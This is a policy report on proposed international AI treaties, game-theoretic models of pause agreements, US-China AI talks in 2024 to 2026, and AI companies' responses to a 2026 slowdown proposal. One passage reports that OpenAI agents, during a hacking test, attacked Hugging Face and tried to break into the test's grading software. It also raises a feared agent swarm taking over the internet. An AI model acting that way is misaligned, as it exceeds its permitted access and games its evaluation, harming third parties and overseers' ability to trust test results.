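A trade ban on the leading AI country would probably hurt the countries imposing it before it hurt the leader. If the United States stayed out of the agreement, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea would have to cut off American companies while relying on American military protection. They would also risk losing the American chips and AI models that their economies use.

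A treaty could instead follow the NPT and let the leader keep what it has, by allowing existing models to stay in use and limiting only new ones. But the leader would still have to give up its chance to extend its lead, whereas China and France could go on enlarging their arsenals after they joined the NPT. The NPT also limited the spread of nuclear weapons during the decades before they joined, and it survived when other outsiders built nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues argue that an AI treaty could not survive one outsider building superintelligence.

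### Three proposals

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that wants a global halt to the development of superintelligence, have drafted a treaty article by article. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a Conditional AI Safety Treaty, under which development may continue unless auditors find the risk unacceptable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025) examines a world in which states slow AI by threatening to sabotage each other's projects. Barnett and Scher also helped write the MIRI draft, and would prefer an agreed halt over deterrence.

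| | MIRI draft | Conditional treaty | Threatened sabotage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Essential participants | United States and China, the first members of its Executive Council (Article III) | United States and China | Nobody has to sign |
| Limit on training | Ban above 10<sup>24</sup> computing operations; approval needed above 10<sup>22</sup> (Article IV) | Audits above a threshold that national AI safety institutes set | Whatever rivals will tolerate |
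| Chips | Members declare all but small clusters (Article V) and normally sell none to outsiders (Article VI) | Members track hardware, and cloud companies report how much computing customers use | No common rules |
| Suspected cheating | Inspection, if the whole Council agrees (Article X) | Routine or challenge inspections | Espionage |
| A state that refuses | Loses access to chips; may face sanctions, then sabotage or attack (Articles VI and XII) | No penalty in the recommendations | Faces the same threats as any other state |

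Refusing to sign the MIRI draft would not by itself justify an attack. Article XII allows an attack only on credible evidence that a state is pursuing superintelligence, and normally only after sanctions and other pressure. But Article II presumes that anyone who exceeds the draft's training limits without permission is pursuing superintelligence. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times the computing that the draft would allow. A non-member that used that much computing to train another model could face cyberattacks, the seizure of its chips or the bombing of its data centres.

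The draft forbids using such action to annex territory or change a regime. Even so, threatening a small state with it is very different from threatening a nuclear power. If China or America refused to join, there would in effect be no agreement, since the draft means for the two to run it together.

Scher and colleagues accept that neither government wants this treaty, but argue that leaders who understood the danger would change their minds. In the meantime, governments could start with confidence-building and transparency measures and add restrictions in stages. This plan assumes that the refusing government has already been persuaded, and offers little help in persuading it.

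Even as a member, the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own sites, because the Executive Council decides by consensus. The other country would then have to rely on its own spies and satellites, which Article X prohibits members from obstructing.

The Conditional AI Safety Treaty would require less of its members. If a safety institute found that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government concerned would have to ensure that the model's development paused. The treaty sets no penalty for refusing to join, but Scholefield and colleagues consider trade and benefit-sharing the most promising incentives. They describe another group's scheme in which certified states would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones. They think this could draw in many other countries if the United States and China adopted it, but if either refused, the scheme would leave out the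 largest market or the largest manufacturer.

The main objection to this treaty is that nobody yet knows how to audit a model well enough to call it safe. Britain's AI Security Institute has acknowledged this limit in its own tests. Scholefield and colleagues reply that auditors could also examine a company's security and management, as they do in other dangerous industries, and could require developers to support their safety claims with several kinds of evidence. Auditing would be harder between rivals because the closest testing may require a security clearance, so each country might have to test its own models and ask the other to trust the results.

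Threatened sabotage is the only one of the three that works without the rival's consent. It resembles a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, in which countries can disrupt another country's project if it seems about to give that country a decisive advantage. The threat of disruption may be enough to make everyone go slowly.

Barnett and Scher object that this kind of deterrence is stable only while states can see and damage each other's projects. Companies would need security that keeps out criminals but not foreign governments. They think states' ability to see and sabotage projects is probably high while frontier training needs many thousands of chips, but they also rate the risk of war as high. A government might mistake an ordinary data centre for part of a race to superintelligence, or answer a cyberattack with missiles. Deterrence could hold back a rival that refuses to talk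 for a while, but the two sides would still need to discuss which projects they would tolerate.

### Designing the way out

A reluctant government may be more willing to join an agreement if it knows how it could leave. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, a paper from a July workshop, Finke (2026) considers an agreement signed by China and the NATO countries to cap training computation. He distinguishes a relaxation condition, which raises the cap, from a termination condition, which ends the agreement.

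He judges seven possible conditions by four standards. A condition should track whether AI has become safer to develop (accuracy), and the parties should be able to tell when they have met it (verifiability). It should also leave governments free to change course (sovereignty) and resemble something that earlier treaties have used successfully (precedent).

| Condition | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
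|---|---|---|---|---|
| No condition at all | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Fixed time limit | Low | High | Medium | High |
| Withdrawal after extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global AI project | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Progress in safety and preparedness | High | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Decide the conditions later | – | – | High | Medium |

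These ratings are Finke's own judgement. He gives accuracy the most weight, followed by sovereignty, so progress in preparedness looks best. But nobody can yet say what would count as enough progress. Experts might agree on a list of safety problems to solve, or require that paid testers fail to make a model produce harmful output, but he doesn't think any one such test would be enough.

He therefore recommends combining several conditions. The cap would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose terms for relaxing it. If the parties could not agree, they could extend the cap by two years or end the agreement. A state could also withdraw after extraordinary events. His main worry is an outsider that suddenly acquires enough chips to compete, and he would leave the withdrawal clause out if there were no such outsider. Withdrawal would require four months' notice, which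 is roughly how long the fastest builder has taken to complete a frontier data centre.

Finke considers the START treaty of 1991 perhaps the closest precedent. It ran for fifteen years and let a party leave on six months' notice if extraordinary events had jeopardised its supreme interests. New START kept that wording but shortened the notice to three months and the term to ten years, with an extension of up to five. The two governments used the extension. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 without invoking the withdrawal clause, and the treaty has since expired.

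A lawful exit therefore does not guarantee that an unhappy party will use it. Expiry is a separate problem because a party that wants the limits to continue needs the other's consent again. Under Finke's plan, a rival that no longer wanted the cap could reject every proposed condition for five years and then decline an extension. If the cap continued until the parties agreed to relax it, the rival would have a reason to negotiate, but also a stronger reason not to sign at all.

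Scher and colleagues worry that a state might join an agreement planning to use its membership to build a chip industry and then withdraw. To guard against this, Article VI of their draft requires the Executive Council's consent for sales of chip-making equipment, though it normally lets members buy chips from one another. Equipment is restricted more tightly because a factory can go on producing chips, which wear out or become obsolete within a few years.

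### An agreement with a clock

Even if no one leaves openly, a pause may become harder to sustain the longer it lasts. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a working paper by an economist at Texas A&M University, models two countries that stop improving their AI but continue safety research. They also keep installing chips, perhaps to serve customers, and computing power doubles every six months. The gap between their best models stays the same, but a country that cheats in the second year has far more computing power to use than it would have had in the first.

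In the main example, the follower is six months behind the leader. If it starts a secret project on the first day of the pause, it needs twelve months to catch up, not six, because 81% of its progress at first comes from ideas that spread from the leader, and there is less left to copy as the gap closes. If it complies for a year before starting, it needs 8.6 months, and after two years it needs 5.7. The leader must detect the violation and restart its own programme within this time, called the response window.

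Gan gives each outcome a value, the same for both countries. A mutual pause is worth 2.5 to each, a race 1.0, and an undetected breakout 3.2 to the cheat. If the other side discovers the breakout in time, it restarts and both are back in the race. Whether a voluntary agreement can hold then follows in four steps:

1. If *p* is the chance of discovery in time, cheating is worth 3.2 − 2.2*p* on average. It is no better than complying, at 2.5, once *p* reaches about 32%.
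2. Inspectors make discoveries at random, at an average rate of *m* a month. The chance of at least one in a window of *w* months is 1 − *e*<sup>−*mw*</sup>, which reaches 32% when *m* is 0.383/*w*. A shorter window needs more monitoring.
3. Monitoring costs each country 27*m*. A pause is worth only 1.5 more than a race, so neither will pay for an *m* above 1.5/27, or 0.0556.
4. The agreement can therefore hold only if *w* is at least 0.383/0.0556, or 6.89 months. Gan calls this the critical window.

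| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed, *m* | Gain over a race after paying for monitoring | Can it hold? |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.0319 | 0.64 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 0.0445 | 0.30 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 0.0539 | 0.04 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 0.0667 | −0.30 | No |

The window falls below 6.89 months late in the nineteenth month. Inspectors could still deter cheating after that, but both countries would rather race than pay for the inspections. Gan discusses a plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China pause for five years.

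Other factors also change the date substantially. Halving the cost of monitoring lets the agreement hold until month 31.8, while doubling that cost rules the agreement out from the start. If computing power doubled every three months, the agreement could hold until month 10.9. If the treaty also required the follower to do as much safety research as the leader, cooperation would be safer and therefore worth more, so the agreement could hold until month 25.5.

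Close rivals have less time. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months. That is too little time for an agreement to begin at the original cost of monitoring, but enough at half that cost.

The dates are illustrative, and Gan says that no evidence guides some of the values behind them. They depend especially on the assumption that being overtaken during the pause is a strategic defeat, but in the same simulation a leader that waited out a three-year pause would still reach the most advanced stage first. If reaching that stage first were all that mattered, the follower would have no reason to break out. With the catastrophe risks from Gan's simulation instead of the milder ones in the example, the agreement can hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would not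 restart even if it caught the follower cheating, so its threat to restart would not be credible.

Even when the condition holds, both countries may still race, as in the assurance game. And 32% is only enough to make cheating unprofitable on average, so a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68% of the time.

### What the clock implies for waiting

A leader could pause while it waits for its rival to agree. In Gan's simulation, a twelve-month pause by the leader alone reduces the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29%, compared with 27% for a joint pause of the same length. But the follower keeps racing and catches up by the end of the year. If the follower offered to join after six months, only six months of the window would remain, less than the 6.89 months needed for an agreement. On these figures, the leader can wait about five months before its pause makes a voluntary agreement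 impossible. If monitoring cost half as much, it could wait about eight and a half months.

If the leader races while it waits, the follower stays at least 9.9 months from catching up, so an agreement remains possible for longer. But the race lasts eighteen months in the simulation, and Gan's assumptions imply about a 29% chance that the leader's own AI causes a catastrophe in the first fifteen months, rising to 75% by the end. Waiting this way is therefore already dangerous in the first year, and much more dangerous in the last three months.

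These risk estimates apply only if whoever finishes first can prevent the other from later causing a catastrophe. If both programmes run to completion, the leader's one-year pause reduces the risk only from 99% to 94%, and a joint two-year pause still leaves it at 79%. A leader that cannot control what its rival does after the leader finishes therefore gains much less from pausing alone. It needs the rival to adopt better safety practices as well as pause.

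The willing side can still use the delay to make inspections cheaper and faster. It can develop tamper-resistant chips, train inspectors and test both in its own data centres without the rival's permission. Before a country agrees to stop, it should also plan how it would restart. In the main example, taking two months to restart after a discovery would bring the limit forward from month 18.9 to month 10.9.

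## The United States and China on AI, 2024 to 2026

The United States and China have never negotiated a pause like the one in Gan's model. Two official rounds of talks on AI are on record, in May 2024 and September 2026. Their most concrete result is a promise to set up a channel for warnings about AI incidents.

### Geneva, May 2024

Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in San Francisco in November 2023, and high-level envoys held the first round of AI talks behind closed doors in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, recalls that Washington sent technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks in detail, while Beijing sent foreign-policy experts who wanted the United States to lift its export controls.

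The governments' separate statements the next day showed the same split. American officials had complained about the "misuse of AI", including by China, without specifying what they meant (Keaten and Chan, 2024, *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites 'misuse' of AI by China*). China's foreign ministry had protested against American "restrictions and pressure". Both sides called the talks constructive and accepted that AI carries risks.

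Both governments had attended, but each had declined the other's agenda. Their delegates could not easily resolve this at the meeting, because one side had sent specialists in testing models, who had no power over chip sales, and the other had sent diplomats, who were poorly placed to compare test methods. The two sides also disagreed about the right forum. China wanted the United Nations to lead on AI governance, which, as Keaten and Chan point out, could sideline the United States.

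### Two years without official talks

In November 2024 Biden and Xi agreed that humans must control any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the White House included this promise in its written account of the meeting. The promise did not require either country to give up weapons or admit inspectors, and it gave them no way to check what each other's commanders would do. It did not involve chips, so the dispute in Geneva did not prevent it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* compares the promise with the Shenzhen understanding of 2026.

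It did not lead to another round of talks. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, finds it remarkable that the two governments went more than two years without an official conversation on AI. Xiao, deputy director of Tsinghua CISS, does not say which side let the talks lapse. China had suspended separate talks with the United States on nuclear arms control in July 2024, and Donald Trump replaced Biden in January 2025.

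When Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a new dialogue between their governments on AI, but left the date, agenda and delegates for later. Xiao calls the decision significant. Stan (2026), in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, is less impressed, because nobody signed anything and chips that Washington had licensed for sale to China were still not being shipped.

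Singer, writing just before the visit, thought the chances were much better than in 2024. Shanghai AI Lab had begun testing models for extreme risks, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark called its results similar to his own company's. Singer proposed that the two governments start by discussing how to test models, while withholding some details, such as the prompts they use to make a model disclose sensitive data.

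Relations got worse over the summer. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released a model called Kimi K3 that surprised Silicon Valley by performing nearly as well as the best American systems. Officials in Washington argued over whether Chinese firms had copied abilities from American models by training on those models' answers, a practice called distillation. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's commerce ministry accused the United States of double standards. China's national vulnerability database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba stopped its staff from using the model.

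### The terms of August 2026

On 30 August Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, published terms for the talks. Its posts often signal official thinking. According to Deccan Chronicle's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026), the United States would have to prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules before any "substantive" discussions. Yuyuan Tantian also insisted that all participants jointly decide what separates real security threats from mere technological competition.

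Much of the post attacked Anthropic. Perfil, an Argentine outlet that carried a longer version of the same Bloomberg report, translates the post's title as "Anthropic has caught the American disease". The post accused Claude of covert surveillance and of overstepping limits on user data, and accused Washington of trying to turn its own safety limits into default rules for the whole world. According to people familiar with the matter, Chinese officials feared that someone could use Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model, as a weapon against China, and they questioned why Anthropic denied their country access to its systems for normal uses.

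Taken literally, the demand was a precondition, but a poor one by the tests that Malhotra and others suggest. The post, as Bloomberg reported it, did not specify whether "the same" rules meant the rules that Chinese companies face, the rules Washington wanted them to face, or one set for every American company. The United States had no general federal law requiring safety audits of AI developers, and Congress was not going to pass one before Xi's visit to Washington on 24 September.

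Beijing did not insist on it either. The two countries discussed AI during trade consultations about three weeks after the post, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid, in-depth and constructive. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* names Bessent and He Lifeng, a Chinese vice-premier, as the leaders of that round. By 26 September, 27 days after the post, both governments had announced a continuing dialogue. Washington might have given private assurances about its companies, but neither government has mentioned any.

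Because of the word "substantive", Beijing could argue that it had kept to its terms by describing the September talks as preliminary. A later Yuyuan Tantian post, reprinted in Wallstreetcn's *玉渊谭天：中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, gives this some support. People connected to the Chinese negotiators told the account's writers that time had been very short in September and that the two sides planned to take up specific issues in November.

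But the later post was also much friendlier. It said that the prospects for cooperation had improved over the previous few months and that both governments were willing. It suggested three subjects for November: a shared way of classifying risks, rules for reporting incidents, and a wider framework in which China would take a full part and more countries would have a voice. The first closely resembles the August demand to jointly draw the line between threats and competition, which had been a condition for talks and was now a proposed subject for them.

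That change makes the August post look most like a bargaining position over the agenda. It was probably also meant for a Chinese audience, given its title and its long list of complaints against an American company. Because it was posted through a social media account, it didn't commit the foreign ministry to anything, and Beijing could drop the demand without a public retreat. For the same reason, Washington could learn little from it about what China would insist on. Xiao's article appeared four days after the post and still described Beijing as having no clear public agenda for the dialogue. Unless she wrote it before the post appeared, she evidently didn't regard the post as an official list of terms.

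### Amodei's essay and Beijing's reply

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling for frontier AI companies to slow down. He argued that a worldwide slowdown would need China's cooperation. He also wanted the United States to keep restricting sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, because a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger", according to ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

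Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, replied two days later that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global governance of AI. Global Times, a state-run newspaper, called the essay a "Cold War playbook" full of provisions to contain China. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, interprets Beijing's underlying aim as an equal role in setting international AI standards.

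Trump disliked the essay's proposal because he saw calls for restraint as a plan to end America's lead. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* reports that he dismissed fears of an AI catastrophe as a "sick conspiracy" intended to help China. The Chinese side objected for almost the opposite reason, seeing such calls as a plan to preserve America's lead.

Guo said that all parties should work together on AI, but China objected to cooperating on safety while the United States held back Chinese industry. Lizzi Lee, a China specialist at the Asia Society, asked what such cooperation would look like if China had only limited access to the most advanced computing.

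Amodei's position can still be coherent, because a country with a secure lead can slow down without being overtaken, and controls don't depend on trusting the rival. In Gan's model, a follower that is short of chips takes longer to catch up by cheating, so controls give inspectors more time. But in the model by Roussel and colleagues, a state that is far behind is harder to persuade to pause than one that is evenly matched, so controls that widen the gap make an agreement harder to reach.

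Export controls could make an agreement easier to police but harder to reach. Amodei's approach works best if fear of an accident is enough to bring China into an agreement. If China mainly fears falling permanently behind, the controls he wants to keep give it a good reason to refuse.

### Chips for safety

One possible solution is a "chips for safety" deal, in which the United States would let China buy better chips in return for Chinese commitments to stronger safety measures. The Chinese delegation in Geneva had pressed for looser export controls, but Singer notes that the idea was rejected in 2024 and thinks Washington should reject it again.

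The case for such a deal is that it would offer China something it has asked for. A country that is short of chips may reasonably ask for compensation if safety limits also slow its AI industry. Xiao describes Washington's position as contradictory because the United States wants to discuss shared risks with China while expanding sanctions and export controls against it.

China could keep any chips it had received even if it later broke the agreement. Suppose a year's supply of chips is worth 10 units to China and the safety measures cost it 4. If the United States ships all the chips at the start, China can drop the measures, save 4 and keep the chips. The United States could instead ship a quarter of them after each three months of compliance. Cheating for one quarter would then save China 1, but it would lose a shipment worth 2.5 if inspectors noticed before it was sent. China would gain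 nothing on average by cheating if the chance of being caught in time was at least 40%.

Smaller shipments therefore help only with inspections, which neither government has proposed. China would also have to trust the United States to send each shipment after China had complied. The chips that had already arrived could train more powerful models, so the United States would have to value the safety measures more than the lead it gave up.

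Another objection follows from Singer's view that both countries have their own reasons to fear the worst accidents. If Washington starts rewarding Beijing for safety measures, Beijing has a reason to hold back even the ones it would have taken without a reward.

China may also value chips less than people in this debate assume. Bessent said in November, according to The Straits Times, that Chinese companies were ordering few H200s, the most advanced Nvidia chip they can buy under licence, as China tries to build its own chip industry. If he is right, offering more chips of that quality would not win much from Beijing in negotiations. Beijing might want the best chips or the equipment to make them, but those are the sales Amodei most wants to prevent.

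### One dialogue with two names

Xi visited the White House on 24 September and called for AI to remain under human control, while Trump resisted curbs on the technology (The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026)). Xi said the two countries could continue their dialogue and work together to prevent malicious uses. Two days later, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes". He put the American lead at a year or more and said, "I'm not looking to open it up", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

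The two governments published separate texts about what they had agreed:

| | White House | China's State Council |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status | The two countries "established" it | They agreed to establish it |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | Exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next exchange | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
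| Incident channel | Agreed, for "SI incidents" | Agreed, for "AI incidents" |

The name mattered to Trump, who thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reports the White House's claim that both sides had agreed to use the new term. Trump wrote that Xi seemed to like it. According to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, the Chinese foreign ministry neither confirmed nor denied this, saying only that it "respects the US side's wording". Its own text kept the old term. Trump could therefore claim that Xi had accepted his name for the technology, while Beijing could show its public that it had conceded nothing.

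The dates could cause a more practical disagreement. An American official could count any exchange before the deadline, perhaps including the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen, which Bessent said on 10 November would advance the new dialogue. China's wording requires an exchange in November, but neither text specifies who has to attend. If officials never held a separate session, Washington could still say it had kept its promise, and Beijing could too if it accepted the presidents' meeting as an exchange.

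Neither text defines an incident, so the two names could also cause trouble when someone uses the channel. Suppose criminals in one country use a modest AI tool to attack a hospital in the other. A Chinese official might call this an AI incident, while an American official who wanted to avoid the subject might reply that the channel was for "super intelligence". That reply would be weak because the White House uses the term for all AI, but the text does not rule it out.

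Berkowitz notes that it is unclear which incidents would be serious enough or what each side would tell the other. In mid-November the public statements still did not specify who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). In a later post, Yuyuan Tantian called for the two governments to settle these questions, set reporting deadlines, and decide what to do about a side that failed to report. That would be firmer than anything Washington has described in public. Xiao suggests a smaller first step, naming emergency contacts in the relevant agencies, because companies and universities have much of the expertise while government has the authority to act.

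Still, China welcomed the result. The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026) appeared two days after the Chinese text.

### The November chip rule

Bessent said in a speech in New York on 10 November that the United States expected the two sides to compare how they evaluate and test advanced models before release, much as Singer had proposed in May, and how they keep human judgment in command. He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries (The Straits Times).

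Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its restrictions on advanced chips. The new rule covered data centres outside China where Chinese companies could rent computing power from chips they could not import. It came three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, although Xiao had advised both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue.

Chinese ministries objected, but Beijing did not cancel anything, whereas in July 2024 it suspended nuclear talks over American arms sales to Taiwan. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that Xi met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any foreign leader since taking power in 2012. China's account of the meeting did not mention chips, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026).

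China may care less about rented computing power than about Taiwan, but the circumstances also differed. Xi was hosting the APEC summit, and the two countries' trade truce was due to expire on 10 January. A quarrel over chips could have spoiled the summit and stalled progress on tariffs. His restraint shows that he would not give up a presidential meeting over this rule, but it doesn't show how he would have treated a lower-level meeting devoted to AI.

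### What Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen

Trump's speech to the other APEC leaders on 19 November was his clearest rejection of international rules on AI. According to VOA, he opposed anything that would "control or stifle" the technology, but also said that "we have to be careful" about its bad elements. He could oppose global regulation and still make a deal with China, but in September he had said that working with Xi on AI governance would hurt American companies.

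Trump reasons that equal limits would hurt the leading country more. That depends on the size of the lead, and his own estimate in September ranged from one year to two. Scher and colleagues had put the nearest Chinese company about six months behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 has since made the gap look small to many in Silicon Valley. If Trump overestimates the lead, he also overestimates how long the United States can wait before it needs China's agreement.

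The next day Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. He described two different promises, first that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that AI should not be autonomous for "major military actions". The first seems to cover a defence system that shoots down missiles within seconds. Under the second, a general could approve an operation and leave the individual strikes to a machine. According to Centrum.cz, the Trump administration has not explained which of these kinds of approval would be enough.

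The Chinese account is vaguer. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes Xinhua's version, in which Xi told Trump that the two countries should "prevent security risks associated with AI" and keep it under human control. The foreign ministry's statement mentioned no specific limits on military systems, so it is consistent with Bessent's but does not confirm it. China could later deny that it had promised anything about military operations, while the United States could accuse it of breaking its word.

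The new understanding covers far more than the November 2024 promise, which concerned only nuclear weapons. But the White House put the 2024 promise in writing, and the new understanding rests on a television interview with the Treasury secretary.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the presidents agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. The official record does not support this. China's account contains Xi's general call for cooperation but no agreed guardrails, and CNA reports that the White House had not yet published an account of the meeting on 20 November. Bessent did not mention such an agreement either when he listed the trip's achievements. The phrase may be a loose description of the understanding on military decisions.

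### Whether the November exchange took place

Before the summit, officials had begun preparing a separate session on AI. UDN reports that the two governments had confirmed it for 27 November, and that their teams had been working online and in person to settle the agenda and participants. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the dialogue as due that month.

It is unclear whether the session took place. Beijing often announces such meetings quickly. American and Chinese agriculture officials met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and China's commerce ministry announced it the next day, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. The defence ministry announced the maritime safety talks in Shanghai, which ended on 20 November, just as promptly (Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting, annual talks*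 (2026)). Beijing would probably have announced an AI session as quickly, so continued silence would suggest that the two sides had postponed it. But they might have met quietly, particularly if they had little to announce.

A postponement alone would not amount to refusal. Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, and either might prefer to save an announcement for then. If they let the dialogue lapse for another two years, as happened after Geneva, scheduling would be a much less plausible explanation.

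### What each side refused

By late 2026 both governments were willing to talk. Their presidents had met three times that year, their officials had discussed AI in September, and the Shenzhen meeting had gone ahead despite a new chip rule.

The United States and China disagreed more about the agenda. The United States was willing to discuss incidents and testing but not its controls on chips. China talked about AI safety in September without getting the controls lifted first, so it has been more flexible than its delegation was in Geneva. It has not accepted that AI safety and chip controls are unrelated, and it wants a say in which risks matter. The two agendas now overlap enough for a useful meeting, for example on how to classify and report incidents.

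Trump's refusal is the clearest. He has publicly and repeatedly rejected global rules and any limit that would slow American AI development. He does so because he believes the United States is winning, and a better-drafted agreement would not change that belief.

China's position on binding limits is harder to judge because nobody has publicly offered it any. Xi's calls for human control are consistent with wanting a treaty, but he also risks very little by making them while Trump is certain to reject one, and they make the United States look like the obstacle. Xi has not named a limit on training or offered inspections.

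In his Caixin article, Gilad Abiri suggests that the dialogue should turn next to what developers must do before they release a system. Either government could propose that both require the same few tests and exchange the results. A modest proposal like this would reveal more than another general appeal. Trump could accept it without slowing any training run, and China would have to decide whether to let a rival see how dangerous its models are.

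## AI companies: the 2026 slowdown proposal and those who declined it

Dario Amodei's September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which annoyed both Trump and Beijing, was mainly a proposal to other American companies. He asked them to adopt pacing. As he defines it, companies keep training new models but take long enough to make each one safe, and outside evaluators confirm that they have.

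Amodei gave two reasons for acting now. AI systems had begun to do much of the work of building their successors, which he thought had sped up progress drastically since about the summer. In July, during a test of their hacking skills, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had also attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to break into the test's grading software. He worried that in 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought an extra year or two would help a great deal, because researchers can learn from how current models misbehave, which they could hardly do with the models of 2023.

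His plan has three steps:

| Step | What it involves | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Outsiders with access like an employee's check that a company keeps its safety promises, and report incidents | Any company can do this alone, and Anthropic promised to |
| Democratic coordination | Companies in democratic countries set common safety standards and limit the rate of unchecked progress | Competitors, with government support where the law is an obstacle |
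| Global coordination | Democratic governments try to reach terms with authoritarian ones | Governments |

Only the first step is unilateral, and it is meant for verification and does not slow anything down. The slowdown happens in the second step. Holland & Knight, an American law firm, says companies might jointly limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training runs they do, and the use of AI to improve AI.

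### What the other executives endorsed

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied the same day. He agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised to admit independent evaluators on the same terms, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* He therefore accepted the first step and the aim of the second, but named no limit that OpenAI would observe.

Elon Musk, who runs the AI developer SpaceXAI, wrote "Dario is right", which did not commit his company to anything. He later added that research was unlikely to slow but that companies could keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Withholding capabilities would not address Amodei's main example, because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, before any release.

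Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also agreed publicly that the pace should be slower, but The Indian Express reports no specific promise from him. Microsoft's head, Satya Nadella, supported independent auditors but warned against letting a few organisations control frontier AI. Miller (2026) writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Altman, Musk and Hassabis endorsed "variations" of the proposal. That is about right, since all three accepted pacing as a subject to discuss but only Altman took on a new duty.

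Even that duty has proved weaker in practice. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) reported in November that embedded evaluators had begun work at Anthropic. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi calls the promises from Anthropic and OpenAI excellent but says neither company gives evaluators full employee access, partly to protect trade secrets.

Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic has hired the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator for $1 billion over five years. It adds that METR, the non-profit evaluator Amodei named in his essay, gets some of its money from a foundation whose co-founder now works at Anthropic. METR says it takes no money from AI companies. But Accenture's contract gives it a reason not to upset Anthropic, and a rival deciding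 whether to trust Anthropic's promises would want someone else to choose and pay the evaluators.

### Zuckerberg's refusal

Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive of Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, declined on 15 September. He did not deny that AI could be dangerous. Every company, he said, already has the responsibility and the incentive to move at whatever pace safe training requires, and can do so by itself. Thomas (2026), in *Zuckerberg rejects calls for co-ordinated slowdown in AI development*, reports his reasons:

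- Competition rewards safety, because customers want models they can trust, and "any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind".
- A company whose model causes harm faces significant legal liability.
- Meta had already delayed its Muse agent to improve its security, without asking anyone else to do the same.
- Meta already used independent evaluators in several areas, and other companies could too.

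Zuckerberg also said that Meta used most of its computing power for user products rather than for AI that improves itself. Later in the month he again opposed an industrywide slowdown, saying that companies could pause over safety concerns and that demand pushed them to make their products safe, according to Reuters' *Zuckerberg pushes back against industrywide AI slowdown* (2026).

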